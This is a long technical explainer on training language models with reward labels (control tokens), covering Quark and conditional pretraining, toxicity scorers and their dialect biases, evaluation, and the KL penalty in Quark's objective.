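# Training language models on reward labels to reduce toxicity and repetition

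## How a score can be used as a label instead of a reward

Reward labelling trains a language model to produce less unwanted text, such as insults or repetition. A scorer (a classifier or a formula that counts repeats) gives each piece of text a number. Software converts the number into a control token and places it before the text. The model then trains on the labelled text as it would on any other text and learns what tends to follow each token. At generation time, the user puts the token for good text before the prompt, and the model continues from there.

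Researchers have used scores as labels at two stages of training. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a pretrained model on its own scored samples. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds the label tokens to the web text used for pretraining.

### Why ordinary training reproduces toxic text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

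$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the weights to make each token in the corpus more probable given the tokens before it. If "idiot" follows "you" somewhere in the corpus, the update makes "idiot" more likely after "you", just as it makes "Paris" more likely after "the capital of France is". The loss doesn't depend on whether the text should have been written. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so a model that reached this minimum would produce insults about as often as they appear in the corpus.

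Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often toxic text appears in training data and in model output. They used the Perspective API, a Google service whose score between 0 and 1 estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In the web text used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of that corpus. They then took 100,000 sentence beginnings from the replica as prompts and generated 25 continuations of each from several models. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and GPT-3, a far larger model trained on far more text, did so for 50%.

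With 25 draws per prompt, even a small toxic rate gives a high chance of at least one toxic continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to give the 48%. That rate is roughly what one would expect from a model that faithfully copied such a corpus.

### Why the score cannot go straight into the loss

A toxicity score can't serve directly as the loss in gradient descent, because it has no useful slope with respect to the model's weights. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A language model outputs probabilities, however, and the scorer receives only the tokens drawn at random from them. If the random draw is held fixed, a slight change to a weight nearly always leaves the text and its score the same, but occasionally it changes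 a word and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Lu and colleagues add that detectors score a complete text rather than individual tokens. A score of 0.9 for a 20-token continuation does not show which token raised the score.

The average score over everything the model might write does have a slope, because the probabilities enter it smoothly. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of continuation $y$ after prompt $x$,

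$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum over all possible texts is too large to compute, so in practice people estimate the right-hand side from a few samples, and the estimate is noisy. Many reinforcement learning techniques for language models exist to reduce that noise.

### Discard, reward or label

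The simplest way to use a score is to discard the bad text. Korbak and colleagues write this filtering as a form of maximum likelihood training. A document contributes its log probability to the objective if its average score is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. Citing earlier work, they argue that removing all the undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities, that high-quality text is already scarce, and that a narrower corpus can amplify social biases. Filtering is also less effective for a model already trained on the toxic text, because large models don't easily forget their training data, and the larger the model, the less it forgets.

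The score can also serve as a reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that Lu and colleagues mainly compare against, samples texts from the model and scores them. It then makes a text's tokens more probable if the score is higher than a learned value function predicted, and less probable if it is lower. PPO clips each update to keep it small, and a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model, keeps the output close to ordinary language. This works, but the additional models often double the number of trainable parameters, and the settings can be hard to tune.

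Or the developer can keep all the text, good and bad, and write the score in front of it. The loss is then the ordinary one with one more item in the context, a control token $c$:

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The model still learns grammar and facts from a toxic sentence, but it learns that such sentences follow the token for toxic text. No gradient has to pass through the scorer, since the score is part of the input. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes conditioning on the reward as a way to bridge the non-differentiable gap between an action and its reward.

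### Why the label works

Write $g$ for the label "good". The definition of conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid x, g) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(g \mid x, y)}{p(g \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the share of all continuations of $x$ that earn the label. It is the same for every $y$, so

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt, good}) \;\propto\; p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(\text{good} \mid \text{prompt, text})$$

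Maximum likelihood training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. For a given prompt and the label "good", the data contain only continuations that received that label, so the model approaches the distribution on the left-hand side of the equation without anyone having to compute the right-hand side.

If 100 of 1,000 continuations of a prompt are toxic, and a labelling gives "good" to 95% of the clean texts and, by mistake, to 5% of the toxic ones, then 855 clean texts and 5 toxic texts carry the label. Conditioning on "good" therefore reduces the toxic share from 10% to about 0.6% (5 of 860).

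Conditioning on the label for clean text leaves more toxicity when the prompt tends to draw more toxic continuations. If 600 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, labelling with the same 95% accuracy gives the label to 380 clean texts and 30 toxic ones, so about 7% of the labelled texts are toxic. Conditioning divides the odds of toxic against clean text by 19 (95/5) for any prompt, so the result depends on the starting odds. If a prompt drew only toxic continuations, conditioning would not change that.

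Researchers usually report whether any of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. If the continuations are sampled independently, the chance of at least one toxic text is about 14% when each has a 0.6% chance of being toxic, and about 85% when each has a 7% chance.

The formula also accounts for the method's gentleness. If two clean continuations are equally likely to earn the label, and the first was three times as probable as the second, it stays three times as probable. Pure reward maximisation has no such property. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that it inevitably collapses the model's output into a degenerate distribution, since nothing in the objective values variety. Adding a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the target to one that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, gives as

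$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $x$ now stands for a whole text and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the conditioning formula with a different weight in second place. Choose the reward so that $r/\beta$ equals the logarithm of the probability of the label, and the two coincide. What differs is the control they offer. A developer can press harder on a reward by lowering $\beta$, whereas a single label can shift the odds only as far as it separates good text from bad. Quark gets further by sampling with its best token, scoring the new texts and training again.

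All of this describes a model that has fitted its labelled data perfectly. The first trial on toxicity came nowhere near.

### Where the idea came from

Control tokens began as a way to choose a style. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text and began every training sequence with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg or a particular Reddit community. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror scene after one code and a positive product review after another. The codes came from structure already present in the data, so they required no extra labeling, but they recorded a text's source and not its quality. The closest thing to a score was the star rating in product reviews, which a user could also specify.

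Gehman and colleagues applied the same method to toxicity. They further trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 150,000 web documents, each beginning with a token that marked it as toxic or nontoxic, and put the nontoxic token before every prompt at test time. They compared this method with four other ways of reducing toxicity. In the table, average maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

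| Method | Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| Control tokens | 0.49 | 44% | 84% |
| Banning a list of words | 0.48 | 43% | 81% |
| Raising the probability of tokens typical of non-toxic text | 0.46 | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic documents only | 0.37 | 23% | 59% |
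| PPLM (a classifier's gradients steer the model's hidden states during generation) | 0.32 | 17% | 49% |

Control tokens performed worst, behind a blocklist of swearwords. PPLM's lead may be slightly overstated, since each continuation took 14 seconds and Gehman and colleagues therefore drew only 10 per prompt, and the maximum of 10 draws tends to be lower than the maximum of 25. The gap between control tokens and filtered training is large, though, and discarding toxic text seems to have worked better than labelling it.

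The filtered model trained on the least toxic 2% of the corpus, while the control tokens were added to a random sample. If the toxicity threshold was 0.5, as elsewhere in the study, only about 3,000 of the 150,000 documents had the toxic token. A token that appears before 98% of documents carries hardly any information, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Each label also covered a whole document, while the test looked at continuations of at most 20 tokens. Korbak and colleagues later found that control tokens work substantially better when placed before each sentence or line. The 2020 result is therefore stronger evidence against coarse, unbalanced labels than against labels in general.

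The same idea appears in reinforcement learning. Standard methods predict the reward an action will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed instead to give the agent the reward as a command, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and to train it to learn which actions fulfil that command. In hindsight, whatever reward the agent collected is treated as the command its actions fulfilled, and this provides the training labels. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They note that in a small enough world, one could take all recorded stretches that start in a given state and earn a given reward, and count the fraction that began with a given action. This fraction is the conditional probability from the previous section, with actions in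 place of texts.

They concede that the method does not formally maximise the expected reward. To raise it, they keep only the best episodes in memory and issue commands for slightly more reward than those episodes averaged. Quark has a similar loop.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains the kind of network that underlies GPT to predict the next action from a sequence of desired future rewards, states and actions. The model learns from a fixed set of recordings, without any new trials. When it is used, the software subtracts the reward just earned from the desired future reward after each step. In a toy example, a model trained only on random walks through a graph found shortest paths when given the highest total reward as its target.

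They also compared labelling all the data with imitating only the best part of it, a comparison Gehman and colleagues had not quite made. On recordings of a mediocre simulated walker, labelling scored 74.0 and imitating the best quarter scored 80.9. For a hopping robot, labelling scored 67.6 and the best of the filtered versions scored 65.9. So where recordings are plentiful, discarding the worse ones can work about as well as labelling. But discarding needs the right cut-off, which one can find only by trying several in the environment itself. Labels should help most where there are too few good examples to train on alone.

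*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as one model that holds a family of policies, one for each target reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names trajectory stitching as the central limitation. Stitching means joining the good opening of one recorded attempt to the good ending of another. Labels on whole texts have a related weakness, because a paragraph with a fine first half and a slur at the end gets a single bad label.

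### Unlearning, and whether this is reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues speak of "unlearning" toxicity and repetition. In machine learning, unlearning can also mean removing particular knowledge or the influence of particular training data, which reward labelling does not do. They compare their aim to model editing, "but for rewards rather than datapoints". Reward labelling only makes a behaviour rarer when the model is given the good token. The model still trains on toxic text under the bad tokens and can produce it when given those tokens. In their experiments, toxicity rises steadily from the best token to the worst. They suggest erasing the embeddings of the worst tokens (the vectors that represent those tokens as input) before releasing a model, but add that this would not fully solve the problem.

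Quark uses the score as a label, but it is still a reinforcement learning method. Lu and colleagues call it an "online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm", and the description fits the problem it solves, since training raises the reward given to the model's own samples. The setting is a one-step bandit, in which the whole continuation counts as a single action with one reward. "Online" means that the current model keeps supplying new samples. "Off-policy" means that the model also learns from texts it would no longer write, because training keeps using every sample, including those from the original model. Quark differs from PPO in its update, which doesn't multiply any gradient by the reward and uses the reward only to choose the token placed in front of the text.

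Labelled pretraining is further from reinforcement learning because the corpus is fixed and the model never trains on its own output. Korbak and colleagues say their conditional training resembles the Decision Transformer, but they use the term "offline RL" only for two other methods. These methods weight each segment's loss by an exponential of either its reward or its advantage over a predicted value.

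## Choosing a scorer and turning its scores into tokens

### Perspective, Detoxify or a formula

Lu and colleagues scored toxicity with the Perspective API. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will run the service only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with the same tool has to finish by then. Jigsaw said it would handle requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. The quota matters because Quark scores new text throughout training, and a single evaluation, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts, takes 250,000 scores.

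An exact repeat was already impossible. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without version numbers or a changelog. It cites Pozzobon and colleagues, who in 2023 rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Lu and colleagues sent their queries between January and May 2022, so training against a later version may optimize a different reward. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. These scores can be used to compare a replacement with Perspective, but not to score text that a model has just generated.

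A developer labelling a pretraining corpus almost has to run the scorer on its own machines. The corpus of Korbak and colleagues has 3.32 billion tokens, or about 130 million sentences at 25 tokens each. At Perspective's response time of 100 milliseconds, scoring them one after another would take five months. Korbak and colleagues instead used a 124-million-parameter version of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. A developer can keep a permanent copy of Detoxify, which was never possible with Perspective. But Detoxify isn't fully independent of Perspective. Its makers trained it on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

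Hartmann and colleagues find no fully satisfactory replacement. OpenAI's free moderation service has the same problem as before, because OpenAI may change the underlying model while keeping its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models with downloadable weights, classify text according to a written policy, so the developer can define toxicity in the prompt. The prompt is then part of the scorer and needs a version number as much as the weights do. A fixed open classifier seems the sensible default for English text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Coin Flip Per Token* to score continuations of RealToxicityPrompts.

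Repetition needs no classifier. Lu and colleagues start from rep-n, the percentage of n-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one, and combine it for sequences of two, three and four tokens:

$$\text{diversity}(y)=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\left(1-\frac{\text{rep-}n(y)}{100}\right)$$

If each word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat" has 11 two-word sequences, of which 6 are distinct. It also has 6 distinct sequences among its 10 three-word sequences and 6 among its 9 four-word sequences. Its score is therefore 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22, while a text with no repeated pair of words scores 1. The formula always gives the same text the same score, but it penalises recurring names in the same way as loops, so an article about the Bank of England scores lower each time it repeats the name.

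### Ranks or a fixed cut-off

Lu and colleagues turn scores into tokens by rank. They reverse Perspective's scale, so that 1 is clean and 0 is toxic, and add every generated text to a data pool with its prompt and score. In each round, they sort the pool by score and divide it into K equal groups, or quantiles, each with its own reward token. They use five groups for toxicity and eight for repetition. Using more groups makes the best group more selective but slightly lowers language quality.

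Suppose the pool holds ten samples, scored 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99. With K = 5, each group has two samples. The model then improves and adds ten more, scored 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, so each group has four.

| Group | Pool of ten | Pool of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 |
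| 3 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 |
| 1 (worst) | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 |

The sample at 0.96 has dropped from the best group to the second best, although its text is the same, so the next time the model trains on it, it will have a different token in front. A sample now needs 0.98 to get the best token, and that token stands for higher scores as training goes on. The other tokens also come to stand for higher scores, with the average in the worst group rising from 0.20 to 0.36. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, too, toxicity fell in every group over the course of training.

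Ranking keeps the groups equal in size however good the model becomes. A fixed cut-off at 0.95 would have kept the sample that scored 0.96 in the good group, and the share of good samples would have grown from 2 in 10 to 8 in 20. As the model improved further, nearly every sample would have passed, and the good token would have carried as little information as the nontoxic token probably did in the trial by Gehman and colleagues.

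However, a high rank doesn't guarantee quality. If every text in the pool were an insult, the mildest fifth would still get the best token. Late in training, the border between the top two groups may fall between scores of 0.97 and 0.98, and a difference that small could be just noise in the classifier.

Korbak and colleagues label each sentence once, before pretraining, using a fixed threshold. Their reward is minus the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify, and they list the threshold as 0.00056. This must mean that a sentence gets the good token only if that probability is at most 0.00056. The standard is strict, since a sentence with a 1% chance of being toxic, which most readers would find harmless, gets the bad token. They tried several thresholds and judged each by how toxic the resulting model's output was and how far the model had moved from GPT-3's distribution. In two of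 their other tasks, generating text without personal information such as email addresses and generating Python code that follows the standard style guide, faults can be counted and the threshold is zero faults.

On a fixed corpus, ranks and score cut-offs are nearly equivalent, because "the cleanest fifth" corresponds to a fixed score. Reusing a cut-off from another corpus is riskier, because it depends on what the score means. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes Perspective's scores as calibrated, so a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily a worse insult. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a set of texts that was half toxic.

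The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose the scores are right for a set in which half the texts are toxic, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. In a corpus where one text in 100 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction changes every score but not their order, so labels based on rank stay the same.

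Another problem with both schemes is that they set their boundaries at the very clean end of the scale. A reward of 0.98 in Quark is a toxicity score of 0.02. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for content moderation, and they note that Jigsaw optimised its bias-reduction work for the higher scores. There is little reason to trust the classifier to distinguish 0.02 from 0.04, yet that difference can decide which token a text receives.

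### How much text one label should cover

Korbak and colleagues remark in their methods section that labels on short segments work substantially better, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible because averaging scores over a document can hide a toxic sentence. Suppose a document has 50 sentences, of which 49 have a toxicity score of 0.001 and one has 0.95. The average is 0.02, so with a cut-off of 0.5, or even 0.1, the whole document counts as good, and the model learns that text like the toxic sentence follows the good token. A document of 50 faintly rude sentences scoring 0.02 each would have the same average, so the label can't separate the two.

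A stricter cut-off causes the opposite error, because clean sentences are treated as bad. When Korbak and colleagues filtered out documents, they used a threshold of 0.00078 on the average score, and under that rule a single bad sentence gets the 49 clean ones discarded with it. If the document is labelled instead of discarded, 98% of the sentences after the bad token are harmless, so the token is nearly useless for predicting the next word. Labelling each sentence puts the bad token directly before the one bad sentence.

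Scoring the whole document at once instead of averaging doesn't solve the problem. Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, which is why Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences first. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, perhaps 80 words of English, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A slur after that point would not have affected the score.

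Chunks of a fixed number of tokens are the easiest unit to produce because they need no software to find sentence boundaries, and every label covers the same amount of text. But Welbl and colleagues observed that a hard cut can split a harmless word so that its first letters spell a swearword, which sets off the classifier. They also found that 20 tokens, the usual length of a continuation in toxicity tests, was sometimes too short to judge, and that the classifier tended to agree better with human raters on longer continuations.

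Scoring by sentence avoids the broken words but still loses context. Welbl and colleagues told their raters to count "in nice houses" as toxic when it completes a sentence that begins "Poor people don't deserve to live". A scorer that received only those three words would label them non-toxic. Similarly, whether a line of Python breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it. Even so, a sentence (or a line, for code) looks like the best unit for a corpus. The question hardly comes up in Quark, because each sample is one short continuation with one label.

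### What the scorer's errors do to the labels

Random scoring errors only weaken the good token's effect on the model's output. Errors concentrated on one kind of text are worse. If a classifier marks harmless sentences in one dialect as toxic more often than harmless sentences in another, the first dialect becomes rarer after the good token in the training data. A model that fits this data well will also use that dialect less often after the good token.

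Welbl and colleagues measured such a difference on tweets. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' name for the English typical of white American users. With a cut-off of 0.5, 72.1% of the first group and 84.6% of the second would get the good token. If 10% of the tweets in a collection were in African-American English, they would make up 8.7% of the tweets with the good token. A stricter cut-off could well lower that share further.

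Some of that gap might reflect a real difference between the two sets of tweets, but a further test suggests that the classifier causes at least part of it. Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and drew 25 continuations of each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the prompts in African-American English and 59% of the others. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. The samples are small and the two measures differ, but the human ratings show no comparable gap.

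Identity words cause the same problem. Among the model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. In a model trained on heavily filtered text, the share among flagged continuations rose to 30.2%, because once most of the real insults are gone, mistakes make up more of what the classifier still flags. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

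The filtered models were also worse at modelling text by and about minorities. Welbl and colleagues trained them on C4, a large web corpus, after removing documents above a toxicity threshold; the strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Loss (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) rose on everything, but it rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English, which widened an existing gap. Filtering also created a new gap between Wikipedia sentences about actresses and those about male actors. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on both (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering the loss was higher for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

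Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods, applied to a mid-sized GPT-2. PPLM, the strongest method in the comparison by Gehman and colleagues, raised perplexity (how improbable the model finds a text) by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The most extreme result came from GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English without GeDi, and close to 400 times at a strong setting. That setting was far too strong to be useful, but the gap grew with the strength of every method they tried. They blame the classifiers' training data, because annotators who don't know the dialect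 misjudge it as toxic, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, which makes the names of those minorities a sign of toxicity.

Neither team tested control tokens. Xu and colleagues expect models that use them to have the same bias, and their reasoning is sound for text written after the good token. But such a model still trains on the misjudged sentences, which are labelled with the bad token, so my guess is that it might still handle text in a dialect it rarely writes. Lu and colleagues accept that their own models inherit Perspective's biases.

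More recent measurements of Perspective itself give no reason to think the problem has gone away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nogara and colleagues that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Perspective also still misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge and contains no offensive words. In a 2025 study, Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human coders on tweets by members of the US Congress. Its best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Incivility isn't quite what Perspective was built to detect, so this result is better evidence about using a scorer beyond its purpose than about Perspective's accuracy on insults. Hartmann and colleagues still rely on Xu and colleagues for the effect on language models.

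### Why evaluation needs a second scorer

A classifier can't detect the mistakes it made when choosing the good texts. In the earlier example, a labelling with 95% accuracy put 855 clean texts and 5 toxic ones under the good label. If the same classifier now grades those 860 texts with the same cut-off, it reports no toxicity, because it already passed all of them, but the true rate is 0.6%. The model trained on these texts will tend to repeat the kinds of toxic text the classifier missed, and the classifier will tend to miss them again.

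A second classifier with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would flag about 5 of the toxic texts and 43 of the clean ones. It would report 5.5%, and nearly all its alarms would be false. Someone who knows its error rates can correct for this:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}=\frac{5.52\%-5\%}{95\%-5\%}\approx 0.6\%$$

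With 860 texts, though, chance alone moves the flagged rate by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the difference the formula depends on. Such a correction needs more texts as toxicity becomes rarer.

Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms that human raters judged non-toxic. The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 for the most heavily filtered model, and 0.17 when a further classifier also screened that model's output. A developer who kept lowering the automatic score at that stage would mostly have been removing harmless text.

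Korbak and colleagues evaluated their models with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. Lu and colleagues also used Perspective for both reward and evaluation, but they added comparisons by human raters, which makes their toxicity result easier to trust. Welbl and colleagues screened output with a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't be used for both selection and evaluation. But the two classifiers aren't fully independent, because the second was trained on a public set of online comments that Jigsaw has also used. Detoxify's training data come from the same family of datasets. Classifiers trained on labels from the same annotators are likely to misclassify the same dialects, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

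Human ratings are the better check, and they can also expose a model that has learned to exploit the scorer. They are also needed for repetition, because a text can avoid repeating any phrase and still make no sense. For toxicity, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 samples per model. To make sure there was toxicity to find, they included more high-scoring texts than a random draw would, then weighted the results to correct for this. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a survey, 30% of them said the work negatively affected their well-being much more than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32% said a bit more.

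## Fine-tuning with Quark, step by step

Quark needs a pretrained model, a list of prompts and a scorer. It trains on the model's own continuations of the prompts instead of a fixed corpus.

### The loop

In the pseudocode below, a higher token number stands for a better group of scores.

```
Inputs: original model p0, prompts X, scorer r, number of groups K,
        penalty weight beta, rounds N, updates per round M

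p <- copy of p0 with K new reward tokens in its vocabulary
D <- empty data pool
for each prompt x in X:
    y <- continuation sampled from p0, given x
    add (x, y, r(x, y)) to D

for round = 1 to N:
    sort D by score and cut it into K equal groups
    label every text with the token of its group
    repeat M times:
        draw a batch of (x, y, k) from D
        loss <- -log p(y | token k, x) + beta * KL penalty
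        update p by one gradient step
    for each prompt x in X:
        y <- continuation sampled from p, given token K and x
        add (x, y, r(x, y)) to D

To use the model: put token K before the prompt and sample from p
```

The reward token goes in front of the prompt, so it can influence every word of the continuation. The loss covers only the continuation.

Lu and colleagues list the steps in a slightly different order, with sampling at the start of each round. Following their order literally would put the best token before the prompts in round 1, before the model has trained on it, while the token's embedding is still at its starting value. Training before sampling avoids this.

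The pool can start with any set of prompts and continuations, such as an existing supervised dataset, instead of the model's own text. The sampling method can also vary. In the toxicity tests, Lu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. For repetition, they produced half of the new texts that way and half by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding produces repetitive text more often, and the sorting works only if the pool holds both repetitive and varied text.

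### One prompt through two rounds

The following example is invented. The prompt is "The referee walked over and", there are five groups, and a score of 1 means clean.

| Continuation | Sampled from | Score | Group in round 1 | Group in round 2 | Group in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "told the idiot to shut up" | original model, no token | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "told him to stop whining" | model after round 1, token 5 | 0.80 | – | 3 | 2 |
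| "told him he had one warning left" | model after round 2, token 5 | 0.97 | – | – | 5 |

In round 1, the pool holds one continuation of this prompt, an insult, and the model trains on it with token 1 in front. The pool has no example of this prompt with token 5, so the model has to generalize from other prompts whose continuations reached the top group. This partly works, since with token 5 in front the model now produces a rude sentence without an insult.

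That sentence scores 0.80, which puts it in the middle group of the enlarged pool. After another round of training, the model produces a harmless continuation that reaches group 5. By then the other prompts have better continuations too, so the sentence about whining drops to group 2. When round 3 begins, the model can train on three continuations of the same prompt, each under a different token. Since the prompt is the same, only the token helps the model predict which continuation follows.

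### The objective

Lu and colleagues train the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{k\sim U(1,K)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\right]$$

The two expectations describe how to draw an example. The software picks a group number $k$ from 1 to $K$ uniformly at random, then picks a prompt $x$ and continuation $y$ from that group, $D^k$. Because the groups are the same size, this amounts to drawing at random from the whole pool. With five groups, only about a fifth of the examples train the model with the token that people will later use.

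The first term in the brackets is the ordinary log-likelihood of the continuation, given the prompt and the reward token $r_k$. Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its weights. The second term is the KL penalty. $T$ is the number of tokens in the continuation, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $p_0$ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed and which never sees a reward token. The dot means that the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. At one position, with $v$ running over the whole vocabulary, it is

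$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_{v}p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

One can work out what a model that fits this objective perfectly would do. Let $q(v)$ be the share of pool texts in which token $v$ comes next, among those with the same reward token, prompt and preceding words. The terms that depend on $p_\theta$ are then $\sum_v \big(q(v)+\beta\,p_0(v)\big)\log p_\theta(v)$, and the best choice is

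$$p_\theta(v)=\frac{q(v)+\beta\,p_0(v)}{1+\beta}$$

So the ideal model is a mixture of the labelled data and the original model. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used for toxicity, the data make up 95.2% of the mixture and the original model 4.8%. If the original model gave "idiot" a 10% chance at some point and the word never occurred there after the best token, the ideal model would still give it about 0.5%. The penalty leaves every token with at least one twenty-first of its original probability, however many rounds follow. A real network doesn't fit its data perfectly, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the penalty's effect than to what a given model will do.

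In reward maximisation with a KL penalty, a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. In Quark, setting $\beta$ to zero just trains the model to imitate the labelled data without also keeping it close to the original model. Quark raises scores through sorting and resampling, so the right $\beta$ for Quark can't be inferred from a value that works in PPO.

### The direction of the penalty

A KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Quark's penalty puts the original model first, so the original model's probabilities weight the sum. The penalty is large when a token that was likely under the original model becomes very unlikely under the trained one.

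Suppose the original model gives "idiot" a probability of 10% and all other tokens together 90%, and training cuts "idiot" to 0.1%. Quark's penalty is then 0.37, while the reverse divergence, from the trained model to the original, is 0.10. If the probability of "idiot" fell further towards zero, Quark's penalty would grow without limit, but the reverse divergence would never exceed 0.11. The reverse divergence is the larger of the two when training makes a rare token common. If a token goes from 0.1% to 50%, Quark's penalty is 0.69 and the reverse divergence is 2.76.

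The direction of Quark's KL penalty therefore suits a developer who worries that the model will lose some of its range. But it also penalizes the model for dropping words the original model would have used, which is what toxicity training is meant to make it do. That may be one reason a small $\beta$ worked best.

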